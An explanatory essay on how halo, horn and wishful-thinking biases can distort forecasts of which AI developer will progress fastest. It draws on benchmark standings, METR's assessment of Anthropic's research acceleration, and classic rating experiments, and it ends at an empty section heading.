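# How favourable impressions bias forecasts of who will make the fastest AI progress

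## The forecasting question and the biases that affect it

The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality raise the judgement of other qualities. Psychologists first studied it in ratings of people, but it can also affect forecasts of which actor (a company, laboratory or country) will make the fastest progress in artificial intelligence (AI). These actors differ in qualities that people admire or dislike, such as their openness in publishing, their care over safety, the talent of their staff and, for countries, the political freedom of their citizens. A forecaster who admires an actor for one of these qualities may also expect it to progress quickly.

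A forecaster might say, "This laboratory will pull ahead because its culture is better." This infers how quickly the laboratory's models will improve, compared with everyone else's, from how its people work together. The inference needs a further premise, roughly that laboratories with good cultures improve their models faster, and by enough to outweigh differences in computing power, money and data. The premise might be true, since good researchers may prefer to work in a pleasant place and may stay there longer. But the forecaster has not argued for it, and the omission is easy to miss because "better" sounds like praise for the laboratory as a whole.

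### Level, rate and who gets there first

"Pull ahead" is also ambiguous. A forecaster who uses the phrase could be asking who has the most capable AI now (level), who is improving faster (rate), or who will first reach a particular capability, such as running a research project without help. The answer to the last question depends on level, rate and how far off the capability is.

Suppose two laboratories have models on the same scale of ability, and each improves at a steady pace.

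| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Score today | 160 | 150 |
| Points gained per year | 10 | 16 |
| Score in one year | 170 | 166 |
| Score in two years | 180 | 182 |

Laboratory A leads today but is progressing more slowly than Laboratory B. Its lead of 10 points shrinks by 6 points a year, so B catches up after 20 months, when both stand at about 177. If both rates stay steady, the time to catch up is the gap in level divided by the difference in rate.

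Who gets there first then depends on the target score. A reaches 165 in six months, while B needs a little over eleven months. For a score of 190, A needs three years and B two and a half. "A will get there first" and "B is improving faster" can both be true, and a forecast that doesn't name the capability can't be proved wrong. The argument from culture is especially prone to this confusion. A good culture, if it helps at all, should affect the rate of improvement, but the most readily available evidence for the argument, that the laboratory has the best model this month, is about its current level.

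### How analysts measure a lead

Most measurements of level start from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An index combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from many developers, built version 5 of its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations, weighted equally across four areas: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

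A series of such scores gives a rate of progress. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI found that the best available models gained 14 points a year after that date, while models without reasoning gained 6.

The choice of tests can affect the measured gap between models as much as the models themselves do. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5 in October 2026, the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download and run it) grew from 3 points to 12. The choice also matters when comparing models across years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it is a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era.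 Models look equal on a test that is too hard for all of them, because they all score near zero, and they also look equal on one that is too easy.

Leaderboards based on users' votes avoid fixed tests. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor sees two anonymous answers to the same request and votes for the better one. Hiding the names helps protect against the halo effect by keeping a developer's reputation out of the vote, but the votes still record which answers people like and don't directly measure which model can do more. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* notes that buyers, policymakers and the press use public leaderboards to decide who leads. The same page forecasts that a Chinese laboratory will reach first place on a major leaderboard such as LMArena or the Intelligence Index, a prediction that is easier to check than the one about culture. The forecast is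 based on narrow gaps in scores, and it specifies that a win on a narrow subtask would not count.

Analysts also express a lead as a lag in time, the number of months between the leader and the follower reaching the same score. Developers release models in jumps, so scores rarely match exactly, and in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three ways round this. For example, the leading models might score 150 in January and 155 in May, and a follower 152 in September. Counting from the January model gives a lag of eight months, which is too long because the follower has beaten that model. Counting from the May model gives four months, which is too short because the follower has not matched it. scaling01 prefers to fit a line through the leader's scores, which passes 152 in the middle of February and gives a lag of about six and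 a half months.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader gains 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is a lag of about seven months. If the leader speeds up to 24 points a year, the same gap is a lag of four months, so the follower appears to be catching up even though the gap in points hasn't changed.

### Standings in late 2026

In November 2026, three American companies held the top places, but which one was ahead depended on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven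 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering.

The strongest Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, against 58 for the leader. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. Kimi still had the highest score of any model tested on one of the nine evaluations, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The second-placed model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released three weeks later and scored 62, 5 points above OpenAI's previous best and 16 above Kimi. Such gaps go out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on 4 December, still puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

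Measured in time, the gap is several months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Ergo is American, so "open-weight" does not mean "Chinese", though many comparisons treat the two as one category. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

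Estimates of the gap in percentages vary more. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year. Kimi's 12-point gap in October was about a fifth of the leader's score. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and dates, but a percentage of an index score is also a poor measure of the gap. On Epoch AI's scale, 8 points is only about 5% of GPT-5's score but corresponds to four months of progress at the frontier.

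These sources broadly agree on the order, with American companies in front and Chinese developers some months behind. They provide much less information about who is improving faster. A persistent lag is not evidence of slower progress, because a follower that stays exactly seven months behind for three years has improved at the same rate as the leader.

### A measured rate: METR's assessment of Anthropic

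Outsiders can rarely measure an actor's rate of progress directly, because its newest models and the records of how they improved are internal. One exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

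The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

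METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR tentatively guessed that most of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives its confidence as about 80%. Readers cannot check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

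The distinction between level and rate came up again in later arguments. It matters to forecasters because a jump raises the level once, whereas a steeper slope adds to the lead every month. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The result also depends on which models the chart includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added, and that someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single jump with no change of pace.

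There is also a dispute about whether the rate of progress on benchmarks is the rate that people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. The projected tasks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's data come from other companies, so they do not contradict METR's doubling, but they are a reason to treat that doubling as a finding about well-specified tasks, which is how METR phrased it.

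Even at face value, the assessment compares Anthropic with its own past. A ranking by speed would need the same measurement at OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers. Anthropic let outsiders examine its data, and Mowshowitz, among others, praised it for that. Openness is different from speed, but it can still bias a forecast, because forecasters have a vivid number for Anthropic and nothing comparable for the others.

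### Four biases

A forecaster who concluded that a laboratory must be the fastest because it let METR in would be showing the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of separate qualities in the same soldier were too closely correlated. A favourable impression is enough to produce it, even in a forecaster who owns no shares in the laboratory, lives in another country and doesn't care who wins.

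The horn effect is the reverse error, in which one bad quality lowers the judgement of the others. A reader who learns that a company treats its staff harshly, or who dislikes a country's government, may also mark down its engineering without any evidence about it. In a race the two errors reinforce each other, because underrating one actor's speed makes its rivals look faster by comparison.

In the compensation effect, people comparing two groups rate the warmer one, which seems friendlier and better-intentioned, as less competent and the colder one as more competent. The halo effect works in the opposite direction. If a laboratory has a reputation for kindness and caution, someone who judges it alone may expect it to be good at everything, including building models quickly. The same person may think it too nice to win when comparing it with a ruthless competitor. Forecasts about who will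 lead are comparisons, so admiration may not always make them too favourable.

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. It can affect forecasters even when they have a low opinion of the actor. A shareholder who thinks a company's managers are fools still wants the company to win, and may overrate its chances for that reason. Someone who admires the company's research but has nothing to gain from its success can also overrate its chances, through the halo effect.

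The two biases often occur in the same person. Someone who values political freedom may admire a democracy and also hope that it leads in AI. If they forecast that it will, the forecast could come from admiration, hope, or sound evidence about chips and researchers, and the forecast alone does not show which. To separate the two biases, a researcher has to change people's impression of an actor without changing their stake in the result, or vice versa.

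## How much a good quality should change a forecast

A forecaster may be right to expect faster progress from a laboratory with talented staff, because better researchers probably find improvements sooner. A good quality can also accompany fast progress without causing it. A rich laboratory can afford both a pleasant workplace and more chips, so a pleasant workplace could be a sign of fast progress even if it had no effect on it. Either kind of link can support a forecast, but only a causal link would help someone who wanted to speed up a laboratory by improving its culture.

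Forecasters go wrong when they assume that a good quality is more strongly linked to progress than it is. The usual measure of a link's strength is the correlation, r, which is 0 when two qualities have no straight-line relation and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. Halo error is the correlation people assume between two qualities minus the true one. If a forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.7 between culture and progress and the true figure is 0.3, the halo error is 0.4. If the true figure is also 0.7, there is no halo error, even if the forecaster admires the laboratory just as much.

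### True and illusory halo

This definition comes from research on ratings, where one person scores another on several qualities. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) gives the example of examiners who mark an essay separately for content, organisation and language use. Students who organise an essay well probably tend to write good sentences too, so the marks should be somewhat correlated. Psychologists call this real correlation "true halo" and any correlation beyond it "illusory halo".

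The excess is sometimes small. In 1981 the psychologist William Cooper compared ratings of videotaped job performances with experts' scores for the same tapes. The pattern of correlations in the ratings was closer to the experts' pattern (0.89) than to people's general beliefs about which qualities go together (0.55). But the raters scored each tape straight after watching it. People who rate from memory may rely more on their general beliefs, and most forecasters of AI progress work from impressions built up over years.

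In other cases, nearly all of the link people assume between a good quality and an outcome is illusory. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, describes an experiment by Talamas and colleagues in which people judged university students from photographs. Ratings of attractiveness correlated highly with expected academic performance but not with actual performance.

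Researchers disagree about whether people's tendency to overestimate the correlation between qualities depends on the true correlation. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Murphy and Reynolds showed people sets of videotapes with widely varying true correlations between qualities. They overestimated the correlation only when it was small. If that holds for AI, the qualities most likely to mislead forecasters are those with little bearing on the speed of progress, such as a chief executive's charm. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found that general impressions affected ratings about equally whatever the true correlation was, so a forecaster who reasons from a relevant quality, such as talent, could be just as biased.

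One problem is that the true correlation is usually unknown. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt argued in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) that every main element of the traditional view of halo error was wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that it is common and harmful. They proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. In *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (1992), Balzer and Sulsky had found no agreed definition of halo.

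Eckes and Jin are more hopeful about separating the two parts. They used a statistical model to find raters who give similar marks on criteria of unequal difficulty. In one set of language examinations, the model flagged three of the twelve raters as possibly biased, although it fitted the data no better than a simpler model with no halo effect. Their result is at least a reason not to assume that everyone who admires a laboratory makes the same error.

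A general impression can improve a judgement. In *Should Consumers Use the Halo to Form Product Evaluations?*, Boatwright, Kalra and Zhang (2008) used decision theory to show that when shoppers lack information about some of a product's features, or find them hard to judge, they have a lower expected error if they draw on their general impression, or halo. The argument is related to the James–Stein estimator, which reduces the total error of several noisy estimates by pulling them part of the way towards a common value.

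The same reasoning could justify some use of reputation when a laboratory publishes little about its unreleased models, but the justification is weaker when a long series of test scores is available. The James–Stein method can also make one estimate worse while reducing the total error across all the estimates, which makes it a poor choice for a forecaster who only wants to know the rate of progress.

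### Matching a forecast to an impression

A forecaster who knows that a quality is only weakly linked to results may still not use that knowledge. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argued that people predict the outcome that best resembles the evidence, without allowing for how unreliable the evidence is. For example, people who read a very favourable description predict very good results.

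In two of their experiments, participants read descriptions of first-year college students that a counsellor had supposedly written after an interview. In the first, each description consisted of five adjectives, such as "intelligent" and "hard-working". One group evaluated the descriptions by estimating what percentage of the class would have descriptions suggesting greater academic ability. Another group predicted each student's class standing at the end of the year.

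The predictions should have been closer to the middle than the evaluations, because many things besides ability affect a year's grades and the counsellor could have been wrong. Equal spread would make sense only if the participants could predict grades perfectly. Yet the predictions were almost as spread out as the evaluations. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 24.0 percentile points for the predictions and 25.7 for the evaluations. In the second experiment, which used paragraph-long reports, the figures were 21.4 and 22.2. Neither difference was statistically significant.

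Another experiment varied the quality of the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky asked three groups to predict the grade point averages of ten imaginary students from the same ten percentile scores, but told each group that the scores measured something different. They told the first group that the scores were the students' standing in that year's grades, so its members only had to convert one scale into another. They told the second that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could score quite differently from day to day, and the third that they came from a test of humour, which was a poor guide to grades.

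| What the score measured | Participants | Standard deviation of predicted grades | Rise in predicted grade for 10 more percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 32 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Mental concentration | 37 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Sense of humour | 35 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

People treated the unreliable concentration test as if it were the grades themselves. They discounted the humour test, but their predictions still implied a correlation of about 0.7 between humour and grades. They also predicted higher grades on average from humour than from concentration, and Kahneman and Tversky report often seeing this leniency when the evidence is weak. Only humour made people cautious, apparently because, unlike concentration, it doesn't sound like academic ability. "Brilliant researchers" probably sounds as closely related to "fast progress" as concentration does to good grades.

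Experts made the same mistake. Officers on the Israeli army's selection board observed candidates for several days, then predicted the final grades that more than 200 of them would get in officer training. The officers knew of research showing that such predictions correlated only 0.2 to 0.4 with the results. Yet their predictions were as spread out as the actual grades, and they predicted the two highest grades exactly as often as the school gave them. The only clear difference was that they predicted fewer failures than occurred.

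Consistent evidence also makes people too confident. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to predict grades from two pairs of aptitude tests, after telling them that all four tests predicted grades equally well. Participants were more confident when the two tests in a pair were correlated, although such a pair contains less information. Suppose that two ratings of a laboratory each correlate at 0.3 with its progress. The best combination of them correlates with progress at 0.42 if the ratings are unrelated to each other, but at only 0.32 if they correlate with each other at 0.8. A forecaster who rates a favourite laboratory highly for openness, talent and care may think they have three reasons to expect fast progress, when all three ratings come from one good impression.

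These experiments were about strangers' grades, and the participants had no reason to admire one student more than another. They show one way an impression can become a forecast, but not how strongly impressions affect forecasts of AI. *Guessing means*, course notes by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, cites a later finding (Ganzach and Krantz, 1991) that people make the error less when they think about the data they are missing. The notes also describe the dilution effect, in which useless information makes people's predictions less extreme.

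### Correcting the forecast

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed procedures for correcting the error. The simplest form of the correction is:

forecast = average + r × (matched value − average)

The average is the usual result for comparable actors. The matched value is the result that is as unusual as the evidence. For example, if a laboratory's culture is in the top tenth, the matched value is progress in the top tenth. The forecaster starts from the average and moves a fraction r of the way to the matched value.

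Suppose, using invented numbers, that laboratories gain 10 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Observers rate one laboratory's culture 2 standard deviations above average, and r is 0.3. The matched value is 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 points. The corrected forecast is 10 + 0.3 × (18 − 10) = 12.4 points.

The good culture therefore justifies a forecast 2.4 points above average, not 8. A forecaster who assumed a correlation of 0.7 would predict 15.6 points, which is 3.2 too many. The excess equals the halo error of 0.4 multiplied by the 8 points between the average and the matched value.

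The corrected forecast is also very uncertain. Knowing the culture rating reduces the standard deviation of the likely gain only from 4 points to about 3.8. If gains follow a bell curve, the admired laboratory has about a 67% chance of gaining more next year than a laboratory with an average culture. Those odds justify forecasting that it will probably improve faster, but not that it definitely will.

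Nobody knows the real value of r for laboratory culture and AI progress. The officers' 0.2 to 0.4 gives some idea of how well people judge others from a general impression. Robyn Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that a university admissions committee's ratings of students correlated 0.19 with later ratings by the faculty. A simple formula based on test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's previous university reached 0.38. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from judging people rather than companies.

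Measuring r directly would be hard because there are so few leading laboratories. With ten laboratories and an observed correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8. If the true correlation were near the lower end, a good culture would be a reason to expect slower progress.

The average needs as much care as r does. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, recommends taking it from a class of past cases that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the case being forecast. He retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, who expected to take 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's expert about similar projects, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years.

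AI forecasters have a shorter history to draw on, and the pace of progress may be changing. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, an average from earlier years is too low for Anthropic, whatever forecasters think of its culture.

### When the rating reflects past success

So far the example has treated the culture rating as separate evidence. But people may rate a laboratory's culture highly because its last model did well, in which case the rating partly repeats what the forecaster already knows. Barry Staw produced a similar effect in an experiment by giving participants invented results about their performance.

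A similar problem arises when the same people judge both qualities. In *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, observers rated both the personality and competence of the people they watched, and their ratings showed all six expected links between the two. The paper warns that a favourable general impression could have produced a pattern like this, and recommends using separate raters or an outside measure of performance.

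The partial correlation shows how much a rating adds to a record. It is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what each shares with a third. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* notes that researchers have commonly treated the halo effect as an excessive partial correlation between ratings. Here the two quantities are the culture rating and next year's gain, and the third is last year's gain. Let a be the correlation between culture and the next gain, b the correlation between culture and the last gain, and c the correlation between the last gain and the next. Then:

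partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.6 and c is 0.5. The numerator is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. The culture rating predicts progress on its own, but it adds nothing for a forecaster who already knows last year's gain.

If the laboratory's last gain was also 2 standard deviations above average, the forecast from the record is 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 points. A forecaster who then adds the 2.4 points for culture counts the same success twice and gets 16.4.

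If b were 0.4, the partial correlation would be about 0.13, and the rating would improve the forecast slightly. For a new laboratory with no record, the original correlation of 0.3 would still apply. Culture could matter even if the partial correlation were zero, because a good culture might have caused last year's gain, in which case the record already includes its benefit.

The forecast of 14 points is lower than the 18 that would repeat last year's success because of regression to the mean. When a predictor is imperfect, extreme cases tend to be followed by less extreme ones. People often invent other explanations for this. Kahneman and Tversky describe flight school instructors who noticed that trainees usually flew worse after being praised for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise did harm. An exceptional manoeuvre is usually partly luck, so the next one tends to be worse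 whatever the instructor says. When Kahneman and Tversky put the problem to psychology graduate students, none suggested regression. Commentators on AI could make the same mistake by blaming complacency when a laboratory follows an outstanding year with an ordinary one.

### Testing for the bias

A good quality may be real evidence, so a favourable forecast alone can't show that the forecaster is biased. Researchers can test for bias in three ways.

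A researcher could describe an imaginary laboratory to many forecasters, giving them all the same figures for its chips, staff and past scores, and tell a random selection of them that it is also generous to charities. Because the selection is random, any systematic difference between the two groups' forecasts must come from that extra information. For a quality that might really matter, such as talent, the researcher would also need an estimate of r, because some difference would be justified if the quality did matter.

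Cannon and Cipriani (2023), in *Quantifying halo effects in students' evaluation of teaching*, studied an Italian university that allocated lecture rooms roughly at random, so good teachers were no more likely to get good rooms. Yet students' ratings of the room correlated between 0.26 and 0.34 with their ratings of other aspects of the course. If the true correlation was zero, all of this is halo error, although a good room may also make a lecture easier to follow.

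The students' answers still had some value. On the larger of the two campuses, though not on the smaller one, room ratings also followed an independent measure of how much space each class had.

Experiments of this kind can miss a bias if the invented quality makes too little impression. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* reports an experiment in which photographs of faces did not bias people's judgements of misconduct cases. The paper acknowledges that a real person makes a stronger impression than a photograph, and that the faces were no longer on the screen when participants answered. Similarly, reading one line about an imaginary laboratory makes a weaker impression than admiring a real one for years.

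The **name-swap test** uses actors' real reputations. The researcher asks the same question twice, changing only the actor's name, and checks whether the answer changes. It works best when each version goes to a separate group, because people who see both may guess the purpose and make their answers agree.

A name also carries information, so it may be correct to change a forecast somewhat because of it. A forecaster who learns that a project belongs to Google rather than a small start-up has good reason to expect more computing power. To test for bias, the researcher has to include such facts in both versions, or ask a question to which the name is irrelevant, such as how good a given piece of code is.

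People can also adjust their answers too little. Using a similar design, Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups the same five personality sketches and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. If the second group thought a man was 50% likely to be an engineer, the first group should have said about 84%. But the average answers were 55% in the first group and 50% in the second.

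The test also has two limitations. A forecaster who admires both actors equally will give the same answer for each, even if both forecasts are too high. And when the answers differ, the cause could be either the halo effect or desirability bias.

A researcher can record how much each forecaster favours each actor, collect the forecasts and later compare them with the results. If the forecasts are too high for favoured actors and too low for the others, the forecasters have given their impressions too much weight. Researchers have tested financial analysts' forecasts of company growth this way.

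Forecasts can be biased by a laboratory's good qualities even if they are not too high on average. In the example above, a forecaster who matches progress to culture predicts 18 points for a laboratory rated 2 standard deviations above average, when the best forecast is 12.4. For a laboratory rated equally far below average, the same forecaster predicts 2 points, when the best forecast is 7.6. The first forecast is 5.6 points too high and the second is 5.6 points too low, so the average error is zero, and a researcher can detect the bias only by comparing errors with ratings.

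This test uses real forecasts of real events, but a forecast that looks biased may instead be salesmanship. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost on average about 45% more than their planners forecast. He attributes such errors partly to honest optimism and partly to planners who deliberately understate costs to get projects approved. A chief executive who predicts that the company will lead in AI may likewise be trying to attract investors, and may privately expect something else.

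Luck is another difficulty, because a single result can settle many forecasts at once. If a thousand people predict which company will have the best model at the end of a year, one unexpected discovery can make one company's admirers look biased and another's look wise. Researchers need results from many separate contests, but so far there are only a few years of AI results to use.

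## Experiments on judging one quality from another

Thorndike's 1920 paper analysed the ratings that army officers gave their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.58 with his ratings of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but there is much less reason to expect them to have better physiques. For three other raters, the correlation between intelligence and physique averaged 0.31. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even".

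He had no independent measure of the men's qualities, so he could only argue that the figures were implausible. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that correlations between ratings cannot show that the effect exists. The qualities may really occur together ("true halo"), or the raters may have different tastes. A football player may like hearty men and think brawny ones handsome, while a drama student may prefer witty men and find lean faces handsome. Both will give high ratings for looks to the men they like, even if liking a man and judging his looks did not influence each other.

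The same could happen with forecasts about AI. A forecaster who admires large companies may also believe that computing power decides the race, and would then expect a large company to win even without a halo effect. To rule out such explanations, a researcher has to change one quality and keep the others the same.

### The warm and cold lecturer

Nisbett and Wilson ran such an experiment with 118 students at the University of Michigan. They all watched a seven-minute interview with a likeable teacher, then another with a Belgian psychology instructor who had a noticeable French accent. Half saw him act warmly, saying that he encouraged discussion and enjoyed the give and take. The others saw him act coldly, saying that he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

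Students who saw the warm version liked him much more, rating him an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the cold version. Most of them also found his physical appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the warm group and irritated nearly everyone in the cold group.

The instructor might have smiled more when acting warmly. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, and their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. A silent video can't rule out a change in his accent, so the result for accent is a little less secure.

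The students didn't realise that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether it had, and most said no. They asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that these things had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them rate these things lower. The students who saw the cold version could have been partly right if the man was unattractive in both versions, but then those who saw the warm version were wrong to think his looks and accent had made no difference. When the experimenters pressed them, most students still denied any influence, some of them heatedly.

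A forecaster who sincerely says they judged a laboratory's engineering on its merits may therefore be mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar point about blind review and conflict-of-interest rules, which they thought should guard against honest people's errors as well as corruption.

These students could see and hear the qualities they were rating. Nisbett and Wilson distinguished this strong form of the halo effect from a weaker one, in which people guess at qualities they know little about. Even the weaker form could bias forecasters of AI progress, who usually have to guess because much of the evidence is inside the companies. But forecasters are judging a matter of fact, how fast a laboratory's models improve, rather than a matter of taste such as whether an accent is appealing.

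Other experiments tested judgements of ability. Landy and Sigall (1974) had 60 male students mark essays, some with a photograph of the supposed author. A well-written essay averaged 6.7 out of 9 when the photograph showed an attractive woman and 5.9 when it showed an unattractive one, and the gap was larger for a poor essay. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students told that a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher than students told he was cold did. It made no difference whether they thought he was a professor of social psychology or of physical education.

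People also base predictions on such impressions. Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972) showed 60 students photographs of people and asked what kind of lives those people would have. The students expected the attractive ones to have better careers and happier marriages, but did not expect them to be better parents. Even a strong halo effect may not extend to every quality, so evidence that people admire a laboratory doesn't show that they overrate its speed.

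### Inferring good qualities from success

In 1975 Barry Staw reversed the usual experiment by changing how successful a group appeared to be and measuring what people thought of its other qualities. Sixty undergraduates worked in groups for 30 minutes on a task called the Financial Puzzle. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had "done quite well" and others that they had "not done too well".

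Members who were told their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive, with better communication and more openness to change, according to Rosenzweig's *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (2007), which applies the finding to business reporting. The good news couldn't have made the groups more cohesive during the task, because members heard it only afterwards. Staw then gave 60 other students a description of a group at work, in writing and on tape, along with a good or bad result. These students' ratings followed the same pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on people wanting to think well of their own group.

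Staw was worried about surveys of organisations. Researchers had found that members of successful groups describe their groups as cohesive, and some had concluded that cohesion improves performance. But if people infer cohesion from success, the same correlation would appear even if cohesion had no effect.

Success may also actually make a group more cohesive. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by Mullen and Copper, looked at studies that measured cohesion and performance more than once. It suggested that performance affects cohesion more directly than cohesion affects performance. A laboratory's staff could therefore work well together because of its last success, and an accurate report that they do could be little help in predicting its next one.

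The same error could lead forecasters to count an AI company's success twice, if commentators infer a good culture from a successful model and a forecaster then uses that culture to predict more success. A description of the culture written before the model's release would be better evidence, because its author couldn't have known how the model would turn out.

### Repeating Staw's experiment

Staw's groups had only just met, and people who know their colleagues well might pay less attention to an experimenter's verdict. Downey, Chacko and McElroy tested this in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance* (1979) by giving the same puzzle to new groups and to groups of students who had worked together for twelve weeks. The new groups reproduced Staw's results almost exactly. The established groups also relied on the verdict, more than the researchers had expected. A laboratory's own staff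 may likewise remember its culture more fondly after a success, so even insiders' opinions of the culture may not be independent of the laboratory's results.

Participants might also have been agreeing with the experimenter out of politeness. Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*, removed the experimenter's verdict. Participants watched a work group, judged for themselves how well it had done, and rated its behaviour. The researchers concluded that the effect did not result from people conforming to the experimenter's opinion.

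*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*, a master's thesis (Moody, 2005), combined 43 results from experiments of this kind, with 4,013 participants in all. On average, good news raised ratings by 0.65 standard deviations compared with bad news (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who heard good news would give a higher rating than one who heard bad news about 68% of the time.

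The effect was larger for ratings of groups (0.86) than of leaders (0.52), and larger for general evaluations (0.98) than for reports of particular behaviours (0.52). An analyst could therefore reduce the bias, but not eliminate it, by asking, for example, how often an AI company's teams share code rather than whether its culture is good. All the experiments tested undergraduates in laboratory settings, and the effect could be different for people who study companies for a living.

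Warning people about the bias may not be enough. In one experiment that Moody describes, raters who had been taught about halo error were less accurate than untrained raters. Asking people to list the relevant behaviours they had seen, and only then give ratings, worked better. Across the few experiments that tried training, the average effect fell to 0.30, and the confidence interval included zero.

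### Whether better ratings lead to better forecasts

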